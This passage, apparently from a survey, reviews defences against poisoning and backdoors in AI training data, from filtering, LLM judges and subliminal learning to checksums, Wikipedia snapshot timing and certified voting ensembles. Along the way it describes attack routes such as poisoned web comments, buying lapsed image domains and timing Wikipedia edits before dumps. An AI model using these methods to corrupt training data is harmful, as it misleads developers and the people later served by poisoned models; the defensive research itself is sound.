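Rewriting has also done well on fine-tuning data. *Be Kind, Rewrite (2026)* tested it against five backdoors in language models. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was at least 68% for every model. On three of the models, all the methods that rewrote the data before training did much better than CleanGen, a defence applied after training. But *Phantom Transfer (2026)* describes poison that makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion. This poison can survive defences that work on the data, and paraphrasing was one of the six defences tested, so a developer who rewrites everything still can't assume that nothing harmful is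 left.

### Changing what the pipeline keeps

The filters' accidental protection may weaken, because developers have a reason to filter less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared models trained on a small random sample of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Small models learned more from the filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. The researchers estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a common set of filters could become the better choice at about 10^30 computing operations. That is far beyond current training runs, but somewhat looser filters could help much earlier.

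They also added random strings and documents with shuffled words, and large enough models coped well with both. However, they measured success by how well the models predicted ordinary text, which a backdoor would hardly affect. They say their finding might not hold for false text that looks like good text, but that they don't see much of it in Common Crawl. An attacker could add some. Without the filters in Graf and colleagues' estimate, the share of pages from which a comment reaches the training set would rise from 0.13% to 2.4%.

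Graf and colleagues suggest several changes aimed at the source of the problem, though they didn't test them. One is to separate readers' comments from the main text during extraction, then delete them or filter them more strictly. Deleting them would close this route wherever the software recognises a comment section. WordPress, a common program for running websites, appears on 85% of pages with comments, so recognising a few page layouts would cover most cases. But deletion would also remove useful discussion. The problem is worse on forums, where users write the whole page. Dolma 3's own quality classifier was trained partly on text from a Reddit forum as an example of good text, so excluding everything users write would remove some of the text its developers most want. Stricter filtering of comments is a better compromise, but it needs a filter that can recognise false claims, which current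 filters can't do.

Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would take little effort and affect fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments. It would also penalise good articles on open websites, and an attacker could avoid it by registering accounts.

The researchers also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as suspicious. This would be a weak signal on its own, because people add innocent comments all the time and a page crawled for the first time has no earlier snapshot. Comparing snapshots would be more useful for finding patterns across the web, such as the same unusual claim appearing under hundreds of unrelated articles within a few weeks.

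Dolma 3's deduplication would interfere with comparing snapshots of a page. Suppose an article consists of 1,000 different pieces of text and a new comment adds 40 more. The two versions would be 96% similar (1,000/1,040), so the software would probably treat them as near-copies and keep only the newer one, with the comment. Developers would have to compare the snapshots before this step. They could also keep the older version instead, which would exclude late additions but lose genuine corrections and updates.

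Website owners can help prevent data poisoning by moderating comments, requiring accounts and limiting how often people can post. They already have a reason to do so because spam annoys their readers. AI developers benefit but can't rely on this, because they don't control the websites.

### Image collections

Developers of image models face the same problem with different filters. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, compare three ways of building large image collections without human labellers:

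- *LAION* takes pictures and their captions from Common Crawl and keeps the pairs that match according to CLIP, a model trained to connect images with text. Its largest dataset has 5.85 billion pairs.
- *DataComp* offers researchers 12.8 billion pairs and a fixed training procedure, so that they can compete to find the best way of selecting data. It is data-centric AI in its purest form, since only the dataset changes.
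- *DINOv2* starts from trusted collections such as ImageNet and searches 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, without using captions. The result is a dataset of 142 million images.

Each method should catch some crude poison. CLIP would give a low matching score to a picture of a cat with a caption about a lorry, and DINOv2's search would not turn up a picture unlike anything in the trusted collections. A correctly captioned cat with a small mark in the corner would probably pass both tests, because it still looks like a cat and matches its caption. These predictions are based only on the pipelines' design, since Gupta and Passerone didn't run poison through them.

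Instead, they built a separate detector to check images after curation and before training. They trained a simple classifier to separate normal images from altered ones using each image's internal representation from ImageBind, a pretrained model with 1.2 billion parameters. They made the altered images with PGD, a standard method that changes pixels step by step to make an existing classifier fail. On one set of 13,000 images, PGD lowered the existing classifier's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 8%.

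The best version of the detector, a support vector machine, trained on only 100 images, half of them altered on average, and classified the other 900 images in its first test without a mistake. It also did best on a larger set of similar images and on two collections of face photographs, which are quite different from the images it was trained on. The evaluation used 176,200 images in all.

The detector performed less well on types of alteration it wasn't trained on. It did well on images altered by FGSM, a simpler version of PGD, but worse on those from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool a classifier. Each of these tests used only 100 images. Gupta and Passerone plan to combine several detectors, one for each type of attack, but this requires developers to know in advance which types attackers will use.

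A more basic problem is that the experiments used PGD, FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which are designed to make a trained model misclassify an image. A poisoned training image has to change what a new model learns, and many backdoors do this with a visible patch or a wrong label rather than subtle changes to the pixels. The experiments included no triggers or false captions. The researchers also did not train an image model on the altered pictures, so it is unknown whether leaving them in the dataset would have done any harm.

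## Screening data by meaning with language models

A large language model can judge the meaning of a training example, which the rules and small classifiers used on web text hardly do. This screening works well when the unwanted text has a recognisable topic, but it is less reliable against false claims on ordinary topics. It can also fail completely, because a model can learn a preference from data in which neither a person nor another model finds any trace of it.

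### Instructions, scores and prices

A language-model judge receives a document together with written instructions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) prints the instructions used to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Following them, Meta's Llama 3 awards each page up to five points. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching. The model justifies its total in up to 100 words and ends with the score. The developer then keeps the pages that reach a chosen threshold.

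A language model judge needs only new instructions to apply a new criterion, while an ordinary quality classifier needs new training examples. A judge can also assess several properties at once. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *propella-1* that a single quality score mixes different kinds of quality. They trained small language models to label 18 properties of each document, including its audience and safety, and released over three billion such annotations.

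A judge is useful to a defender mainly because it has learned about the world from data other than the data it screens. This is why poisoned labels didn't mislead the model that Zhu and colleagues used to compare images with their labels. A developer could likewise use a judge to check whether the claims on a page are true, though the FineWeb-Edu instructions don't include this check.

Cost limits how much data a language model can screen. For *MuRating* (2025), researchers paid $9,740 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o compare 300,000 pairs of texts, with 20 predictions per pair. That is about $32,500 per million pairs, so screening 10,000 fine-tuning examples at the same rate would cost about $325, which most companies can afford. Pretraining data costs far more to screen. *LittleLearner* (2026) puts the cost of labelling all of FineWeb-Edu at about $46 million, even at the prices of Gemini Flash,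 one of Google's cheaper models.

Developers usually have a language model score a sample of the data, then train a small classifier to imitate its scores on the rest. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi language model whose developers had a judge model rate 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and toxicity, then trained smaller classifiers on the ratings.

### Missed documents and false alarms

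A classifier trained to imitate a language model judge can lose much of what the judge adds. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave web pages higher scores in all 26 subject areas after they were rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. The error came partly from the judge. On 100 documents, human annotators following the same instructions scored an average of 0.77 points lower than the judge. The researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most with rephrasing, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages, but an attacker could deliberately write in the style of Wikipedia to raise a page's score.

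Using a language model as a judge also doesn't guarantee better data, as usually measured by the accuracy of models trained on it. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared models trained on data from different classifiers. Average accuracy was 51.3% with a classifier that imitated a judge and 51.4% with DCLM's simpler classifier.

A stricter threshold lets fewer unwanted documents through but discards more good ones. LittleLearner, for example, was meant to know only what American children learn up to the fifth grade. Its developers set their filter so strictly that almost no harder text passed in two test collections, but it kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable text. A developer worried about a few hundred poisoned documents would have to make a similar choice.

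### Removing a topic from a model's knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that filtering data by content can make a model safer. It concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Developers can train such a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but others can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers instead removed text about dual-use biology (research that could also help someone make a weapon) before training the model.

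Their filter had two stages. A language model first extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on the topic. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, including about 92% of the pretraining documents, were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then determined which of the others to remove. It used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

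Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data, and tested them on questions about dual-use biology. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model can't compare the options. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

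To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topic. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of dual-use biology from it.

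The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding another safeguard, circuit breaking, helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with passages supplied in the prompt.

The computing cost of an attack is also low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then restored the lost performance for about $80 at most by fine-tuning on those proteins. The obstacle is getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

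Filtering words and phrases instead of whole documents can preserve more good text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by hiding individual medical words and phrases. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent figure of about 1/30. Even poor classifiers worked well if the researchers lowered the threshold, at the expense of more false alarms, and trained the models for long enough. A filter like this could remove poisoned comments and keep the honest articles above them, provided that it could recognise the comments.

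The unwanted text in these experiments was fairly easy to recognise, because a paper on virology contains the vocabulary of virology and isn't written to evade a filter. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works equally well on every kind of behaviour, since models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt afterwards. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Many backdoors resemble these tendencies, because a model needs no specialist knowledge to favour one company or write gibberish.

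### False medical claims among true ones

Misinformation has the same topic as the correct information around it, so removing the topic would remove both. In *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how much misinformation a model can safely be trained on. They replaced part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical articles written by AI. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, reports that misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce medically harmful text. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, that share is a million tokens, or 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each.

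The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to identify the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers can't use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety. This poison needs no trigger, unlike a backdoor, so a patient who asks an ordinary question may get a harmful answer.

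According to the review for health systems, it is impractical and too expensive for experts to screen all the training data. Alber and colleagues instead check the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags those with no match in the graph. This catches about 90% of the harmful content, according to the news report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*.

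The check works even when no one knows whether the model is poisoned, or with what. But it depends on a reliable database, and a correct finding too recent to be in the database would look like an error. Medicine has such databases, but no comparable one could settle whether Boeing is better than Airbus, the kind of claim used in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their training data, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the dual-use questions. They suspect that a language model rewriting documents one at a time produces errors too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief.

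### A preference passed on through numbers

In the cases so far, a careful enough reader could in principle find the harmful text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, in which there is no harmful text for a reader to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with open models.

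One copy of a language model, the teacher, gets a standing instruction that it loves a certain kind of animal, for example cats. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without receiving the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the training.

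Nief and colleagues trained their students on 10,000 such examples. In one experiment, Alibaba's open model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love wolves.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the term "covert influence" for cases in which a student model acquires a teacher's bias from data that shows little or no trace of it to a human reader or a language-model judge. A judge examining the number lists one by one would have no reason to reject any.

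### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same original model, but not between independently initialised models. They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. To illustrate the theorem, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its output on number prompts is 2*a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *b*.

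Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *b* by 1, which also raises the teacher's output on numbers by 1. The student starts from the original weights and trains only to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so with a step size of 0.1 it raises *a* by 0.2 and *b* by 0.1. The student's preference for owls therefore increases, although its training data contains only numbers.

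Now suppose another student comes from a different model, whose output on numbers is 2*a* − *b*. Training has to lower *b* to raise that output, so this student's preference for owls falls.

In a full-sized model, let *Δ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be the matrix of how each weight affects each output on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately *JΔ*. One gradient step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is the step size. Multiplying the two changes in weights together gives

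*Δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*) = *η*‖*JΔ*‖².

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's new preference affects its outputs on those prompts at all. So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only one training step from the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may recover less of the teacher's change when the teacher has moved far from that starting point.

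### What later experiments found

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the cat experiment changed only the teacher's instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the numbers lost nearly all their effect. Reversing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. The same vector represents different things in different models, which would explain why the effect usually weakens when the teacher and student are different models.

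A shared start turns out to help greatly without being essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students from small Pythia models and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference:

| What teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
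|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can also be fragile. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, leaving out the model's usual opening instruction at test time cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. They saw the effect only with LoRA, which saves compute by fine-tuning a small addition to the model, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. An attacker couldn't rely on number lists to corrupt an unknown model. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes an open model on text generated by another version of the same model.

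### Judging a dataset as a whole

The effect of a training example can depend on which model wrote it and which model trains on it. In subliminal learning, the same list of numbers can shift one model's preferences and leave another's almost unchanged. Most screening methods in use don't account for this, because they give each example a score as if quality were a property of the example alone.

The effect can also depend on the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number appeared in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern within a list. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A developer with clean lists for comparison could detect such a shift by counting numbers across the whole dataset. The text anomaly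 detectors that Furukawa and Oprea tested look for unusual examples, but a single example need not be unusual here.

Sometimes the influence passes through the teacher's probabilities instead of the text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own training text, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each possible next word. The researchers screened the text for words related to the animal, but the student still picked up the preference. Developers often train small models on the probabilities of larger ones, and a judge that reads only the text would miss this influence.

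Researchers have begun to look for signals in whole datasets. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that, in one version of the experiment, the average gradient over the data correlated with the teacher's hidden bias, but the model's internal activations did not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to recover a hidden trait as readable text from an entire dataset.

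These methods are still far from dependable. In *Phantom Transfer*, language-model judges and word counts stopped standard poisoning attacks, but a subtler poison still worked against all eleven data-level defences the researchers tried.

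## Defences that do not need to recognise the poison

Some defences work without telling poisoned examples from clean ones. Records of where data came from can show that a file has changed since someone checked it, but not whether it was harmless to begin with. Developers can also train many models on separate parts of the data and use their most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that a small number of poisoned examples can't change a particular answer. This method greatly lowers accuracy on all but the easiest image sets, and the proof covers far too few poisoned examples to protect the pretraining of language models. Altering every training image lowers accuracy less and often weakens the poison, but only in certain kinds of attack.

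### Data that change after someone has checked them

Provenance is the record of where data came from and whether anyone has changed them since. It belongs to data maintenance, one of the three missions of data-centric AI described by Zha and colleagues, and is the part of data-centric AI closest to ordinary computer security. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two gaps in provenance that no check of the content can close, because the content is harmless when it is checked.

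The first gap affects large image collections. Many of these are only lists of web addresses and captions, because republishing the pictures would be expensive and could break privacy or copyright law. Each user has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections, for $60.

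To test whether this mattered in practice, the researchers bought a few lapsed domains, returned only error messages and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on that copy misclassified their chosen picture in 60% of trials. They searched two collections for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

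The second gap is in the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on, which are released twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy preserves whatever was on the page when it was made. Because the copying follows a predictable schedule, an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing any pages, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English copy. Bans and limits on editing would reduce that figure in practice. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English.

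### Checksums and delayed copies

A checksum closes the first gap. Curators calculate a cryptographic hash of each picture when they collect it and publish the hash with the picture's address. The hash changes if even one pixel does, so the user's software recalculates it after downloading and discards any picture that doesn't match.

The curators have to calculate each picture's hash when they collect it. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Hashes calculated that day would have matched whatever a new owner had put there.

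Checksums also reject a great deal of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, and a checksum would reject all 1.8 million altered ones. A perceptual hash, which ignores small changes, would keep most of them, but attackers can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash. Anyone with the money and the legal right to keep the original files can avoid the problem.

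Users also have to run the check. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them. After the researchers warned them, the curators of six large collections added hashes. The researchers also added a verification option to the most widely used download tool.

Wikipedia could close most of the second gap by holding each copy of its pages for a day and applying any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime before releasing it. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia could instead copy the pages in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random time would be online for about a tenth of that period, and the copy would miss it about 90% of the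 time.

Both measures depend on someone noticing the edit. A plausible false sentence on a page that few people read could outlast any reasonable delay. Neither checksums nor delays help much with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators. For such data, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a caption for a picture only if the pair appears on many websites. That would make attacks harder, but it would also discard rare material, and someone who can post the same comment under hundreds of articles might still pass the test.

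### Signed records and official advice

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to keep a signed, append-only record of their data. Whoever changes the data signs the new version. Software verifies the record before each training run, and if the check fails, the developers stop and look for the change. The agencies also recommend checksums and delayed copies, and suggest asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no data known to be compromised. They advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now.

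At the made-up steel plant, a signed record would stop anyone from swapping photographs after they arrive, but the dishonest supplier could still sign and submit poisoned ones. If a customer later complains about a scratched sheet, the engineers can use the record to pull every photograph from that supplier, including correctly labelled ones that no inspection would have singled out. This would be harder if the supplier traded under several names, as in Lee and colleagues' shell company attack.

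Some of the agencies' other advice is more useful against attacks on overall accuracy than against backdoors. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but Souly and colleagues found that this hardly affects the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs. The agencies also write that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack and a gradual change points to natural drift, but a backdoor usually causes neither.

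NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is more cautious in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and proposes combining access controls, data sanitization and proof of provenance and integrity. For attacks on overall accuracy, it suggests protecting a dataset's integrity after sanitization, which prevents changes to the cleaned version but leaves in any poison the cleaning missed. It warns that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. The agency presents its proposed defences as options for developers and doesn't set a minimum.

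### Separate duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act addresses data quality and poisoning separately. Article 10 covers data governance for high-risk systems, including checks for bias. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A company therefore can't assume that a well-curated dataset satisfies both articles.

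Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline shows that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how much protection against poisoning will be enough.

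### Training separate models and letting them vote

The NSA and its partners also suggest combining several models, since poison may affect only some of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, had already turned that idea into a certified defence, a training method with a proof that no poison below a stated size can change a given prediction. The method has three steps:

1. *Split the data.* The developer chooses a number of parts, *k*, and calculates a number from the content of each example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. The remainder after dividing that number by *k* determines which part the example joins.
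2. *Train one model on each part.* No model sees another model's data.
3. *Take a vote.* Every model classifies the new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part of the training set based only on its content, so adding one example doesn't move any other. If the assignment depended on position in a list, one insertion at the top could move every later example to a different part. They also fix the order of the examples and the random choices made during training, so the same part always produces the same model. Adding or deleting one example can therefore change at most one model.

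Suppose the steel plant sorts defects into several kinds and trains 250 models. For one photograph, 160 models vote "scratch", 60 vote "dent" and the other 30 choose something else. In the worst case, each poisoned example changes one model's vote from "scratch" to "dent", which cuts the lead of 100 by two. "Scratch" still wins by 111 to 109 after 49 poisoned examples, but 50 can produce a tie at 110.

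In general, the number of changes that can't alter the answer is

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner, *n*₂ is the number for its closest rival, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term *t* is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle ties in favour of the lower number. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. In the steel example, the guarantee covers 49 added photographs but only 24 altered ones.

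The developer can calculate this from the training set whether or not it is poisoned. If an attacker added no more than 49 photographs, the clean data would have produced the same answer. The developer doesn't have to find the added photographs, but does have to assume a limit on how many there could be, and the answer may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to poison.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. But a chalk mark drawn over a scratch might hide it from any model, however carefully the training data was prepared.

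### Certified results and what they cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of added or deleted images at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee:

| Image set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
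|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models. Training more models raises that limit but leaves each one less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, 50 models train on about 1,000 images each, and 250 models on about 200. The 250 models agree less often, and the guarantee falls from nine images to five. The digits are so easy that a model can learn something from 20 of them, so a vote among 3,000 models still works well.

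The guarantee covers only nine poisoned images, or 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training set, whereas Tran and colleagues' backdoor used 250. It also lowers accuracy to 70% on a task where ordinary networks exceed 90%. Training takes relatively little compute because each model sees only a small part of the data, and all 50 models can be trained in about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. However, every prediction requires running all 50 models.

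The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy and tolerated 392 false labels. This defence would suit a steel plant that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but not one that buys photographs from a supplier.

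Splitting the data works worst for rare cases. If the plant spreads its 20 photographs of hairline cracks over 50 parts, at least 30 of the models are trained without any photographs of cracks, and they may outvote the rest. If we assume again that the best learner needs five examples of a defect, at most four parts could contain enough cracks for a model to learn from. Even if those four models vote unanimously, their vote is safe against only one poisoned photograph, because two could produce a tie.

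In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi show that if their conjecture is true, partitioned training with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. That leaves room for useful improvements, but larger gains would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples, such as those built on good pretrained features, or from more clean examples of the rare case.

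### Getting more from the same vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by letting the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way, so that each model trains on more data. This raised the share of test images with a guarantee by at most 3% to 5%, depending on the image set.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In the steel example, the 30 models that had chosen other defects would choose between "scratch" and "dent". If 25 of them preferred "scratch", its lead would grow from 100 to 120. The full calculation must also allow for poison that changes which classes reach the second round. Combined with an improved version of Levine and Feizi's method, the run-off beat the best earlier results by about 12% to 27%.

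*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one bad example is enough to take over a model. If each model could withstand four false labels, an attacker who has to change 50 votes would need 250 false labels instead of 50. The researchers calculate each model's exact tolerance and find that a few robust models can give a stronger guarantee than many weak ones. Their calculation covers only label changes and very wide networks, and they leave ordinary networks to future work.

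The method also works on some data whose examples depend on one another, such as graphs of linked records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs by assigning each link to a single part, based on the features of the two records it joins.

### Why partitioned training doesn't suit pretraining

A language model's developers would want a guarantee against at least 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Since the guarantee can't exceed half the number of models, they would need at least 500 models, even if all of them voted the same way. If the developers split Dolma 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 500 models, each would get about 12 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 600 million parameters, the smallest size that Souly and colleagues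 trained. To produce each word, the developers would have to run 500 weak models instead of one capable model.

Voting also works less well on text than on photograph labels, because a question can have many good answers rather than one right one. Models whose answers would mean the same thing may still vote for different next words.

The later stages of training are more promising because they use less data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test on preference data, which teach a model which of two answers people prefer. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data so that OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, would bring up a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. They compared a single model with a group of 20 models that voted on each word. Across three subjects and two settings for the randomness of the output, the attack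 succeeded 9% to 47% of the time on the single model and at most 3% of the time on the group.

That is far more poison than any vote among 20 models can provably withstand, so the result is only empirical. The vote probably works partly because a model that mentions Starbucks in a third of its answers does so at varying points, so a majority rarely produces the word at the same point. An attacker who planned for the vote might make the models more consistent in where they mention it. Splitting the data also protects only against poison in the preference data. If all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, poison in its pretraining text reaches all of them.

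### Altering the data to weaken the poison

Developers of image models routinely train on altered copies of their pictures to improve accuracy. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested whether two strong forms of this augmentation also weaken poison. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Either can weaken the association between a trigger and the attacker's label, and CutMix sometimes covers the trigger completely.

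CutMix did better against backdoors. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a test in which every training picture in the attacker's chosen class carried a small patch. CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, and the model was about as accurate on clean pictures as one trained on clean data. Mixup helped when only part of the class had the patch, but not when all of it did.

In the backdoor test by Borgnia and colleagues, CutMix even raised accuracy by 9%. Some of this gain probably comes from undoing damage caused by the attack, because when every training picture in a class carries a patch, an undefended model may learn the patch instead of the objects and then fail on clean pictures of that class. The researchers also report that the defence remained effective against attackers who adapted to it. These results support Zha and colleagues' claim that augmentation improves robustness,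 although one attack in seven still succeeded in the hardest test.

Differential privacy, which NIST mentions, is a more formal way to limit how much any single example can affect the model. Developers add noise during training, which usually lowers accuracy. Borgnia and colleagues compared augmentation with differential privacy, among other methods, and present augmentation as a way to avoid that loss.

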